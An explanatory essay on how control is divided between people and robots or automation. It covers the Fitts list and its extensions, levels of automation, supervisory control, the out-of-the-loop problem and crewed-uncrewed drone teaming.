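# Human-autonomy teaming, manned-unmanned teaming and the Fitts list: how control is divided between people and robots

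## What it means to divide control between a person and a robot

Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a system people do and which machines do. It is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and its examples come largely from cockpits, control rooms and, more recently, robots. Three approaches to it are the Fitts list, which compares what people and machines are good at; manned-unmanned teaming, which gives crewed and uncrewed vehicles standing roles; and human-autonomy teaming, which treats the machine as a member of the team. A designer who uses any of them has to decide who is in control, and "control" has several meanings.

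In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a US fighter, directed a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by Anduril, while both were in the air. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force's description of the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives" to the drone. The drone's software carried them out, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force wants such drones to serve as what Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, calls "loyal wingmen".

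F-22 pilots had already done something similar with another drone, the MQ-20 Avenger. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) describes a flight on 21 October 2025 in which the pilot commanded the drone from a tablet. The best source for the commands is General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*, the manufacturer's account of an F-22 demonstration. It lists commands to perform a tactical manoeuvre, adjust a waypoint, fly a combat air patrol and engage an airborne threat.

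Whether the F-22 pilot controlled the YFQ-44A depends on what control means. If it means doing the task, the pilot did not, because the software flew the drone. If it means deciding about the task, the pilot was partly in control. The pilot chose what the drone should attempt, but an order to patrol an area doesn't specify when to turn or how hard to bank, so the software decided those details. Control can also mean the authority to overrule what the machine is about to do, which a pilot can hold for a whole flight without using it.

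A weapons test shows a further difference between these meanings. The U.S. Air Force announced on 15 July 2026 that a YFQ-44A drone had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target. In the Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, General Dale White says that such aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". According to the same statement, a human operator decides whether to release any weapon, keeps command of the aircraft throughout, and so has the authority to call off the firing. This is the stated policy of the service buying the drone. Demands for meaningful human control arise from the worry that a pilot in a fast fight might not be able to use that authority well. Meaningful control requires enough understanding, time and power to intervene for a person to be responsible for what the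 machine does.

### Automation and autonomy

People tend to call the software in a drone like this "autonomy" and the autopilot in an airliner "automation". Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) define both terms in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. Automation does a narrow, well-defined job that a designer can program in advance. It may adjust itself as it works, but only under conditions its designer or operator has already fixed. Autonomy can make decisions independently of human control and respond to situations nobody designed it for, and it has some authority to direct its own actions.

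The YFQ-44A, which the Air Force calls "semi-autonomous", is hard to classify by that test. Firing within limits a pilot has set sounds like automation, but working out its own manoeuvres in a changing fight sounds closer to autonomy.

Lyons and colleagues doubt that inspecting the machine can settle the matter. They argue that machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so the line "lies in the eye of the human beholder". They support this with a plausible thought experiment rather than a measurement. A pilot trusts an autopilot with his life and thinks no more about it than about choosing a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably balk at a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman. His life depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases, but he can easily verify what the autopilot does, while he has to trust that the drone will help when he needs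 it.

The premise about determinism looks weaker than it did in 2021. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) lists non-deterministic behaviour among the defining features of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind much of today's AI. But I doubt that randomness alone makes a machine self-directed, since adding it to a thermostat would not make the thermostat self-directed.

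Some researchers define autonomy in a way that assumes an autonomous machine is a teammate, which is one of the main points in dispute about human-autonomy teaming. Lyons and colleagues, for example, endorse a definition of autonomy as technology "capable of working with humans as teammates". It is safer to treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how much of its own course a machine can set, and over how wide a range of conditions.

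### Supervisory control

The older name for what the F-22 pilot was doing is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a computer runs the continuous control loop of sensing, comparing with a target and correcting. Tsamados and colleagues quote the engineer Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, in which the key word is "intermittent". The person sends commands and receives feedback from time to time, while the computer acts on the world continuously through its own sensors and actuators.

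Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five steps, which Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a US Army review, apply to drones and ground robots:

1. Plan. Before the automation starts, the person works out what task to do and how to do it. For a wingman drone, that might mean a patrol area and some limits on engaging.
2. Teach. The person gives the computer the plan, by programming it or by sending it orders.
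3. Monitor. The person watches that the action is going to plan and looks out for failures.
4. Intervene. The person takes control back once the machine has reached its goal, or breaks in during an emergency and sets a new one.
5. Learn. The person uses the outcome to plan better next time.

The steps usually run in this order and may repeat within one mission. Chen and colleagues add that harder tasks need more planning and teaching, and that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how well the person planned and taught. A badly specified order leads to an interruption later. The person does no hands-on work until they step in to take over.

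### In, on and out of the loop

Supervisors differ in how much they decide themselves. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot act until that person approves, and on the loop if the machine will act unless that person stops it. A person is out of the loop if the machine acts without needing approval or allowing a veto. These positions match three levels on the ten-level scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce. At level 5 the computer acts with the operator's approval, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 10 it ignores the operator.

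Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off by a broken radio link, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. One person can also have different degrees of control over different tasks at the same time. Under the Air Force's rule, a human is in the loop for releasing a weapon, but nobody approves each turn the drone makes on the way.

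### The out-of-the-loop problem

"Out of the loop" also has a psychological meaning. A person who only monitors a robot loses awareness and skill, and so takes over late or badly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it can affect even someone with full authority to intervene.

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gave the classic account, drawing mostly on process plants. Designers may think the operator unreliable and try to remove him, she wrote, but they still leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and most of them involve watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

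Taking over control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. A former expert who has spent a long time watching may be a novice again. The operator also needs a mental picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes early to do this. Someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time, and the alarm probably means that the process needs unusual handling.

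Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail. More fundamentally, if a company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. Because the most successful systems rarely need human help, they may need the greatest spending on operator training.

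A 2018 road accident shows how a person's monitoring of an automated system can fail. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, examined the crash, in which an Uber test car under automated control killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to monitor the car, had been looking at her phone during the trip. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the impact.

Air France flight 447 is an example of a crew failing to take over successfully from automation. The sequence is known almost to the second because investigators recovered the flight recorders. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, carrying 228 people. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed at 2:10:05. The speed readings disagreed,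 and the autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier.

The disconnection surprised the two copilots, and the one flying pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. It stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died. The original fault, wrong speeds on the displays, had lasted about a minute at most, and the engines worked normally to the end.

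Bainbridge had described this kind of problem 26 years earlier. She noted that an aircraft in the air cannot simply shut down, so somebody must stabilise it, and that manual responses can "buy time" only if people rehearse them often on a realistic simulator. The two copilots had never trained in flight at high altitude to handle the aircraft by hand or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. BEA also faulted the wider safety model, which assumed that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the fault.

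Tsamados and colleagues cite the crash as a case of the out-of-the-loop problem, which fits the evidence that the pilots lacked practice and lost their grasp of the situation. Two features of the cockpit fit that explanation less well, because they could have misled even a pilot who had been flying by hand all night. The cockpit did not clearly show that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed fell very low, even if the aircraft was still stalling.

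Accidents are also weak evidence of how common the problem is. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, who gave people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated control task. The aid improved performance on the main task and a side task. But about half the participants followed it when its diagnosis was wrong, and those who had worked with the most automation did worse when they went back to manual control. Manzey and colleagues recommended medium levels of automation wherever people need to keep their manual skills.

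Automation can still improve performance. Bainbridge herself cited work by Ephrath and Young in which people did better with manual control when managing a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. But according to Tsamados and colleagues, organisations often respond to a failed takeover by adding more automation, which leaves the next operator with even less practice.

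### The three frameworks and their names

The Fitts list, from a 1951 report edited by Paul Fitts, sets out what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, so that a designer can assign each task to whichever does it better. Later versions, grouped here as the Extended Fitts List, keep the comparison but update the entries or add levels, stages, uncertainty or cost.

Manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T) is the joint operation of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, usually with the crew in command. It fits a categorical view, in which people and machines are different kinds of agent and this difference determines their roles, rather than any measured ability.

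In human-autonomy teaming (HAT), a partly self-directed machine fills a role in a team and coordinates with people towards a shared goal. Designers of these teams pay most attention to interdependence, the ways one member's work requires or benefits from another's.

"Man-unmanned teaming" and "crewed-uncrewed teaming" are variants of "manned-unmanned teaming". General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, used "crewed-uncrewed teaming" for the October flight. Writers use "human-machine teaming" for two different things. Singsit (2026), in *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*, applies it to commanding a drone from a fighter, which is manned-unmanned teaming. Tsamados and colleagues apply it to people and AI systems that share control as collaborators, which is close to human-autonomy teaming, and they contrast it with supervisory control. Chen and colleagues,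 however, treat teaming between humans and software agents as one way of defining supervisory control.

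## The Fitts list and its extensions

The Fitts list comes from a report about air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board was planning new navigation and control equipment, and it funded ten psychologists to work out what research on human operators the plans would need. The group visited control facilities, manufacturers and government agencies that summer. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), devotes most of its 84 pages to displays, radio speech and research methods, and the list takes up only a few pages of one chapter.

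The psychologists needed it because they couldn't plan research on controllers without some idea of what controllers would be doing. They described four possible systems:

1. A fully automatic system, with people needed only to build and maintain it.
2. An automatic system that people monitor, taking over when it breaks down.
3. A semi-automatic system in which people routinely perform certain critical functions.
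4. A system that people run, with better displays, computers and communication links than they had in 1951.

To help choose between these, the group asked what people could do better than machines and what machines could do better than people.

### The eleven statements

Six of the statements are about people and five are about machines. All of them compare people with the machines of 1951.

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
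|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to a control signal, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when they need it | Reasoning deductively, which includes calculating |
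| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of the entries rest on measurements. The human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. An example of machines' advantage in speed comes from an experiment in which researchers disoriented blindfolded pilots in the air, then uncovered their eyes and told them to level the aircraft by its instruments. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would have responded much sooner.

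Other entries are closer to everyday observation. People can recognise their own car in different light, from different angles and when it is covered in dust, which no instrument of the time could do. An experienced controller can handle a new kind of emergency by drawing on similar ones. On flexibility, Fitts and colleagues argued that a machine will try only the kinds of solution its designer planned for.

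The two entries on reasoning use logic's distinction between deduction and induction. Deduction means working out what follows from rules you already have, and computers were already faster and more accurate at it than people when the list was written. Induction means forming a general principle from many observations, as a scientist does, which no machine could do until the development of machine learning.

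The entry on erasing information looks odd today. Fitts and colleagues were thinking of jobs in which someone has to remember a few facts, use them and then forget them before the next case. People are bad at forgetting in this way. They are also bad at doing several things at once, because someone using their highest abilities is "essentially a one-channel computer". They can combine activities well only after a lot of practice, and even then they may be switching rapidly between them.

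### From a list to an allocation

Fitts and colleagues called these statements a starting point and did not turn them into a design rule. The rule comes from reading the list literally. On that reading, according to de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, a designer automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to the human operator. The procedure has three steps:

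1. Break the job into functions. Abbass (2019), in *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, does this for driving a car. Someone or something has to observe the surroundings, work out where the car is, detect hazards, plan where to go next, choose the speed and steer.
2. Compare the person with the machine on each function, using the list or measurements of these particular people and machines.
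3. Assign each function to the better performer.

A designer applying the Fitts list to an air traffic controller's job in 1951 would have given machines the calculation of when ten aircraft will arrive and the routine check that a new clearance doesn't put two aircraft in the same place. The controller would have kept decisions that take judgement, such as what to do about a pilot who reports smoke and low fuel. Watching a radar screen for a faint signal is harder to assign, because people are better at detecting faint signals but machines don't get bored, and the list has no rule for weighing one entry against another.

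Robotics researchers use a similar procedure on factory floors. *A Capability-Aware Role Allocation Approach to Industrial Assembly Tasks* (Lamon, De Franco and colleagues, 2019) breaks an assembly job into a sequence of "atomic actions" and uses a metric to assign each one. The method also lets agents do an action together, which a literal reading of the Fitts list does not.

Comparing abilities is only one way to fix an allocation in advance. Abbass describes two others, from work by Rouse and Rouse. "Leftover" allocation automates every function that a machine can do and gives people what remains. "Economic" allocation automates a function only if doing so is worth the cost. Leftover allocation is easy to confuse with the Fitts list, but it automates even functions that a machine does badly and a person does well, which the Fitts list would give to the person. Bainbridge was criticizing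 leftover allocation when she complained that operators inherit an arbitrary collection of tasks. Leftover allocation is also close to what Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, calls the predominant view among engineers, which is to automate as much as possible and keep human involvement to a minimum.

### The report's own warnings

Fitts and colleagues hedged the list heavily. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and that some of their statements about people were little better than informed opinion. They wanted much more specific information before anyone tried to decide how best to divide the work. They also left out cost, though they noted that for any fixed budget there is probably one best combination of people and machines.

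Their strongest warning was about monitoring. In jobs with long periods of inactivity, they wrote, people become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. Someone expected to take over in an emergency also needs to understand the traffic before the emergency begins. They concluded that a monitoring job is one of the worst ways to keep a person alert, which counts against the second of their four systems.

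They proposed that machines monitor people instead of the reverse. The equipment would make it impossible for anyone, in the air or on the ground, to break a basic safety rule, such as by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had done something similar long before. Staff kept the trains moving, while automatic equipment had the main responsibility for preventing collisions.

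Fitts and colleagues were not entirely consistent about how sure they were. They called their conclusions on alertness well supported, but in their research plan they treated the claim that people cannot monitor automatic equipment efficiently as a hypothesis to test, perhaps by studying power plants and military lookout posts. They knew of apparent exceptions, such as the people who monitored electrical substations.

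They also warn that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand, a point Bainbridge also made 32 years later. They add that people need tasks that keep them active and interested, and that automating a job doesn't remove human error, because people still make mistakes when they maintain and calibrate the machine.

They also suspected that the comparison might change under stress. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely during disasters, and people who knew the systems thought human operators would have put at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues did not claim this was a general law and proposed checking it against records from wars and floods.

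A designer who follows only the three steps will miss all of this, because none of it is in the eleven statements.

### Ten levels of automation

Researchers have revised and extended the list many times. De Winter and Dodou's examples include versions by Chapanis in 1960, Bekey in 1970 and the US Department of Defense in 1987. "Extended Fitts List" is a descriptive label for this family of methods. It has no known founding text and can't be credited to any one person.

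Some revisions of the Fitts list change only its entries. *A Utilitarian Approach to the Structure of Human-AI Teams*, by the US Army researchers Hawkins and Cassenti, includes a table labelled "Fitts' List" with ten entries for people and ten for machines. It assigns creative thinking to people and work in extreme environments to machines, neither of which is among the eleven statements of the 1951 list.

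Other revisions change the method. Under the literal reading, a function belongs either to the person or to the machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea equipment at MIT, replaced that choice with the ten-level scale whose levels 5, 6 and 10 match being in, on and out of the loop. In the version that Cummings reproduces, the full scale runs as follows:

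1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
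9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the person.

A designer using the scale still breaks the job into functions, but at the third step picks a level for each one. For example, a search robot may have to choose which room to enter next. At level 3, it shows its operator three candidate rooms. At level 5, it proposes one room and waits for approval before entering. At level 6, it proposes a room and enters after thirty seconds unless the operator stops it.

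Different parts of the scale measure different things, so the numbers do not track a steady rise in a single quantity. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing. At levels 7 to 9 the person has no say beforehand, and the levels differ only in what the person is told afterwards.

Mica Endsley's twelve-level scale, which Abbass sets beside Sheridan's, puts similar arrangements in a different order and focuses more on how the person and the computer share information. At Endsley's level 8, the computer picks the best option and needs the person's consent. At level 9, the person picks, but only from the computer's list, and cannot override it. So she counts choosing from a list as more automated than approving the computer's choice. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, narrowing the options is level 3 and acting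 with approval is level 5. The arrangements don't match exactly, because level 3 doesn't forbid the person to do something else. But the reversal shows that "more automated" can mean either that the computer makes more of the choices or that the person has less room to depart from them.

Neither scale tells a designer which level to pick. Hawkins and Cassenti offer two ways of choosing:

- The designer can analyse the mental skills that a task requires, work out what percentage falls on each side of the Fitts list, and set the level to match.
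- The designer can run an experiment with people working at different levels.

They recommend the experiment where possible. The percentage method has an obvious weakness, since a task can be nine-tenths calculation and still depend on one judgement that a person should make.

The experimental evidence they cite favours the middle of the scale. Cassenti, Roy and others varied the level of automation in a cyber-security task and found worse performance and lower trust in the automation at both extremes. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) attributes this to operators taking more part in normal running at intermediate levels, so that they know more about the state of the system and can fix a problem faster. This agrees with the advice from Manzey's fault-diagnosis experiment to use medium levels where manual skills matter. But as Hawkins and Cassenti point out, ruling out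 the ends of a five-level scale still leaves three levels to choose from.

Cummings has found that the numbered levels can mislead designers. She told a workshop on drones that her engineering students are very literal and will "design to level five" if she mentions a level five. She said that a single mission will have several levels at once, depending on the function and even on the phase of flight. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) includes her account of the problem.

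### A level for each stage

The ten levels are mostly about who has the authority to make a decision. But before anyone can decide, someone or something has to gather information and make sense of it, and afterwards someone has to act. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated these stages and let each have its own level:

1. Acquiring information, for example by scanning with a radar.
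2. Analysing it, for example by working out which aircraft are on course to collide.
3. Deciding what to do.
4. Carrying out the decision.

A designer now chooses four levels for each function, one per stage, instead of a single level. With ten levels at each stage, there are 10,000 possible combinations.

The missile test in July 2026 shows why it is useful to rate each stage separately. A human decides whether to release a weapon, so the third stage sits at level 5 or below. The software can then run the firing sequence, so the fourth stage is highly automated. A single number for the whole function would leave out the software's work if it were low, or the human decision if it were high.

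The four stages can also describe a common proposal for working with AI. Hawkins and Cassenti cite Cassenti and Kaplan's argument that, when uncertainty is high, AI should process and summarise incoming information and a person should make the decision. This means high levels of automation at the first two stages and a low level at the third.

Using the same ten levels at every stage is awkward, however, because they are worded for choosing and approving actions. A time limit for a veto makes sense for a missile but not for a temperature reading. For the first stage, a designer has to adapt the scale, perhaps so that it runs from raw data, through a display that highlights the important items, to one that shows only those items. Endsley's second level, at which the computer highlights key information or removes irrelevant information, is a step of this kind.

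The stages also affect one another. If software filters the information, a person with full authority at the decision stage still decides only on what the software let through. In one of Abbass's cases, the AI makes sense of the situation and a human does everything else, and biased analysis can lead the human to an unfair decision. In another, the AI also makes the decision and the human keeps only the power to execute it. The human may then not know enough to judge the decision but may still be accountable for it. A low level of automation at the decision stage is therefore weak evidence that a person is in control, unless the designer also looks at the two stages before it.

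### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

Cummings starts from the kind of thinking a task requires and how uncertain the situation is. She developed her scheme after more than a decade of trying to get engineers to think about the human operator early in a design, and found it worked better with students than the lists did.

The first three of Cummings's categories come from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, and consists of correcting the difference between how things are and how they should be. Rule-based behaviour means recognising the situation and following the right procedure for it. Knowledge-based behaviour means using a mental model of how things work to form a plan when there is no procedure to follow. Cummings added expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge under very different and uncertain conditions. By her definition,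 a pilot who has dealt with many system failures has more expertise than one who has flown the same number of hours without any.

| Behaviour | Example from flying | Cummings's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Holding heading, altitude and airspeed | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule-based | Finding and following the procedure for an engine warning light | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
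| Knowledge-based | Deciding in 2009 to land a US Airways jet with failed engines on the Hudson River | Use automation to organise, filter and combine data |
| Expertise | Sizing up an unfamiliar failure quickly, after experience of many others | Leave the reasoning to people, with automation helping as a teammate |

Uncertainty increases down the table. It can come from outside the system, such as birds flying into an engine, or from inside it, such as a sensor failing. The categories have no sharp boundaries, and a task's category alone isn't enough to decide whether to automate it. For example, parking a car and obeying a police officer's hand signals both seem like ordinary parts of driving. In 2014 cars could already park themselves, but interpreting hand signals was extremely difficult for driverless cars because computer vision handled uncertainty poorly.

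A designer using the scheme first asks whether the sensors can supply all the necessary data, reliably enough to approximate what a trained person can do. If they can, a skill-based task is a good candidate for automation. Cummings gives the example of self-driving mining trucks, which work day and night in all weathers and steer so consistently that engineers have to add variation to stop them wearing ruts in the road. The designer then asks whether the environment or the sensors are uncertain enough to need human supervision. If they are, the designer asks whether people can make up for the weaknesses without becoming overloaded, and whether automation can help reduce their uncertainty.

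Cummings sees a significant opportunity for people and software to do better together than either could alone on rule-based tasks. A route planner can find the quickest path through known roads faster than any person. But it uses only the variables its designers chose, so it may send a driver towards an accident it has no information about. A person who knows about the accident can correct the route.

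She argues that people and computers make a stronger team, especially under uncertainty, and cites an experiment in which one operator supervised several robots on a search task. Results were up to 50 percent better when the operator could coach the highly automated system than when it worked without coaching. At the 2018 workshop she described more mixed results from a limited experiment on flying a drone. Supervisory control helped in normal conditions but could slow the response in a simulated accident, although it did no worse there than manual control.

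The lower half of the table has dated faster than the upper half. In 2014 Cummings judged that knowledge-based reasoning and true expertise were beyond computers for now, and she called software that learns to recognise objects from unlabelled images still quite immature. AI systems now do much work that requires expert knowledge, so a designer can't assume that a person reasons better just because the problem is hard. The advice about sensors doesn't depend on how well computers reason. On Air France 447, for example, the blocked probes would still have sent false airspeeds to a better autopilot.

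### Comparative advantage

Read literally, the Fitts list leaves a person with nothing to do when a machine is better at every task. Hawkins and Cassenti address this problem with ideas from the economics of trade. The person or machine that does a task more efficiently has an absolute advantage in it, while the one that gives up less other work to do it has a comparative advantage, which they also call a relative advantage. A person can be slower than a machine at every task and still have a comparative advantage in one of them.

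In an invented example, a robot and a person are searching a damaged building. They must map six rooms and judge six finds, such as containers that might be dangerous. The robot takes 2 minutes to map a room and 3 minutes to judge a find. The person takes 10 minutes to map a room and 6 minutes to judge a find. The robot does one thing at a time, and for now only speed matters.

The robot is faster at both tasks, so assigning each task to the better performer gives both to the robot. It spends 12 minutes on the rooms and 18 on the finds, so the job takes 30 minutes while the person stands by.

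A better division comes from comparing how much mapping each gives up to judge a find. The robot takes 3 minutes to judge a find, in which it could have mapped 1.5 rooms. The person takes 6 minutes, in which they could have mapped only 0.6 of a room. The person gives up less mapping, so the person's comparative advantage is in judging and the robot's is in mapping.

Comparative advantage shows which kind of work to move to the person first, but the designer still has to work out how much of it to move. If the robot did all the mapping and the person all the judging, the person would need 36 minutes for six finds, which is longer than the robot needs for the whole job.

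| Division of work | Robot's time | Person's time | Job finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does everything | 30 min | 0 min | 30 min |
| Robot maps, person judges all six finds | 12 min | 36 min | 36 min |
| Robot maps and judges three finds, person judges three | 21 min | 18 min | 21 min |
| The same, with three handovers that each cost the robot 3 min | 30 min | 18 min | 30 min |

The third division is the fastest possible without splitting a room or a find. It works even if finds turn up only after the robot has mapped the rooms they are in. With one find in each room, the person can start after 2 minutes and finish after 20.

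The last row includes handover time, which the simple comparison leaves out. Suppose the robot has to stop for 3 minutes to hand over each find, perhaps to send images and explain where the object is. The robot would also need 3 minutes to judge the find itself, so handing finds over saves no time, however many it passes on. A handover helps only if it takes the robot less time than judging the find. If each handover took 1 minute, the job would take 24 minutes.

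Hawkins and Cassenti give a similar two-task example with hypothetical times. The computer is faster at both tasks, and the human is worth using only if the computer can't do both at once. They add that computers are usually so much faster that the relative advantage disappears. Strictly, the person would still have a comparative advantage, but it would be useless. If the robot in the example took 2 and 3 seconds instead of 2 and 3 minutes, it would finish everything in 30 seconds, long before the person had judged one find.

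For that reason they expect trade-offs to be closer on other measures, such as error rate or people's confidence in the result. But they confuse relative with absolute advantage in one example. They say people have a relative advantage in handling customer complaints because people understand emotions better. If people handle complaints better than a computer, that is an absolute advantage, and they would already get the job under the original Fitts list.

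Accuracy also changes the search example. Suppose the person is slower at judging finds but makes fewer mistakes, and handovers again take no time. The team finishes in 21 minutes if the person judges three finds, 24 if they judge four, 30 if they judge five and 36 if they judge all six. Hawkins and Cassenti suggest using Pareto optimisation for such cases, which means discarding any division that another division beats on one measure and at least equals on the rest. All four divisions remain, because the more accurate ones take longer. Someone still has to choose among them by deciding how much extra time is acceptable to avoid a mistake.

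### What the method assumes

All these versions of the list require abilities to be stable, measurable and separable by task. The search example relied on all three, since the robot always took 3 minutes to judge a find, somebody had timed it, and the time was the same whoever did the rest of the work.

Stability is the easiest of these to doubt. Abbass points out that a function that suits a person under a normal workload may need to go to a machine when the person is overloaded. One response is adaptive allocation, in which functions change hands during the mission. Abbass describes three ways to trigger a change:

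- A critical event occurs, such as an emergency.
- A continuous measurement, for example of the person's workload, shows that a change is due.
- A model of the person's performance predicts that they will soon be overloaded.

Adaptive allocation repeats the comparison of abilities as conditions change. Switching control between person and machine can distract people and disturb their grasp of the situation. People also need enough warning before a switch. If an autopilot detects bad weather five minutes ahead, the pilot has time to get over the surprise, understand the situation and prepare, but five seconds would not be enough. Somebody also has to decide whether the person or the machine has the authority to make the switch.

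Machines also improve between missions, and people can lose their skill at tasks allocated to machines. A comparison of the two that was right when a designer made it may be wrong a few years later.

Reaction times are straightforward to measure, but judgement is much harder. Fitts and colleagues knew this, and their research plan included working out how to measure human performance so that it could be meaningfully compared with a particular machine's, and how much individuals would differ. Designers also have to measure an ability under the conditions of the actual job, because someone who can see a lit match at 15 miles may miss a plain signal on a screen after an hour of watching.

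The substitution assumption is that tasks are separable, meaning that a designer can reassign one between person and robot without changing the others. This becomes harder to believe as the tasks get smaller. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) divided even position control and force control between a person and a robot working on the same physical blending task.

In the search example, the person might need longer to judge an object in a room that only the robot has seen. If each find took them 8 minutes instead of 6, their three finds would take 24 minutes. The robot's mapping would have slowed the person's judging, and the team would lose a third of the 9 minutes it saved by sharing the work.

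## Objections to allocating tasks by ability, and how the list has held up

The best-known modern objection to the Fitts list starts from a problem that the search example illustrates. A designer who had timed the person beforehand, in rooms the person had mapped, would have based the plan on the wrong search time.

### The substitution assumption

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that comparing abilities cannot help people and automation to coordinate. "MABA-MABA" is a nickname for the Fitts list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Their target is the substitution assumption, and their argument has three steps:

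1. Someone who allocates by ability treats the strengths and weaknesses of people and computers as fixed.
2. Automating a task transforms the work that people have left, and they adapt their skills and routines to it.
3. The abilities the designer compared are therefore not the ones people will have once the machine is running.

*Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) gives the example of a pilot who controls the aircraft's pitch by hand while an autothrottle controls engine power. The two tasks are less separate than they look, because pitch and speed affect each other. When the autothrottle changes the speed, the nose moves and the pilot has to correct it, so automating the throttle also changes the job of flying by hand.

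Good evidence supports the second step. Bainbridge's process operators lost skill when they only watched, and so did the people in Manzey's fault-diagnosis experiment. But the conclusion goes further than the steps support. They rule out comparing abilities once, on paper, and treating the result as settled. A designer can still compare abilities that change by building a prototype, letting people work with it for a few weeks and then measuring again.

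Dekker and Woods wanted designers to stop asking who does what and ask instead, "How do we make them get along together?" According to de Winter and Dodou, Lintern replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up function allocation. This seems right, because someone has to decide to install an autothrottle before anyone can ask how it and the pilot get along. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of coordination are hard to test, because a designer can't tell from them whether to automate a particular function.

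Some later researchers have taken a middle position, in which deciding who does what is only part of the question. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and others, who concluded that allocation is about exploring the trade-offs between alternative divisions of work. A designer who follows this advice draws up several allocations and compares how each would affect people's jobs and their trust in the machine.

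### Whether people and machines are comparable

An older objection is that nobody should compare people with machines at all. Jordan, an early critic of the list, raised it in 1963, when specialists were complaining that ten years of work had produced no adequate method of allocation. De Winter and Dodou report that he still thought the facts in every version of the list were correct.

Jordan objected that to compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe what the person does in engineering terms, such as speed or force. Once engineers have that description, they can in principle build a machine that does the job better. Jordan wrote that a machine can replace man "to the extent that man becomes comparable to a machine". He concluded that people and machines are complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent, and machines are consistent but inflexible.

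In 1987 the psychologist James Reason framed the same idea as a dilemma. A machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, and the remaining tasks need a flexible human. Fitts had made a similar point in 1962, writing that if engineers could not build a machine to match a person at some function, this only showed how little psychologists understood the function.

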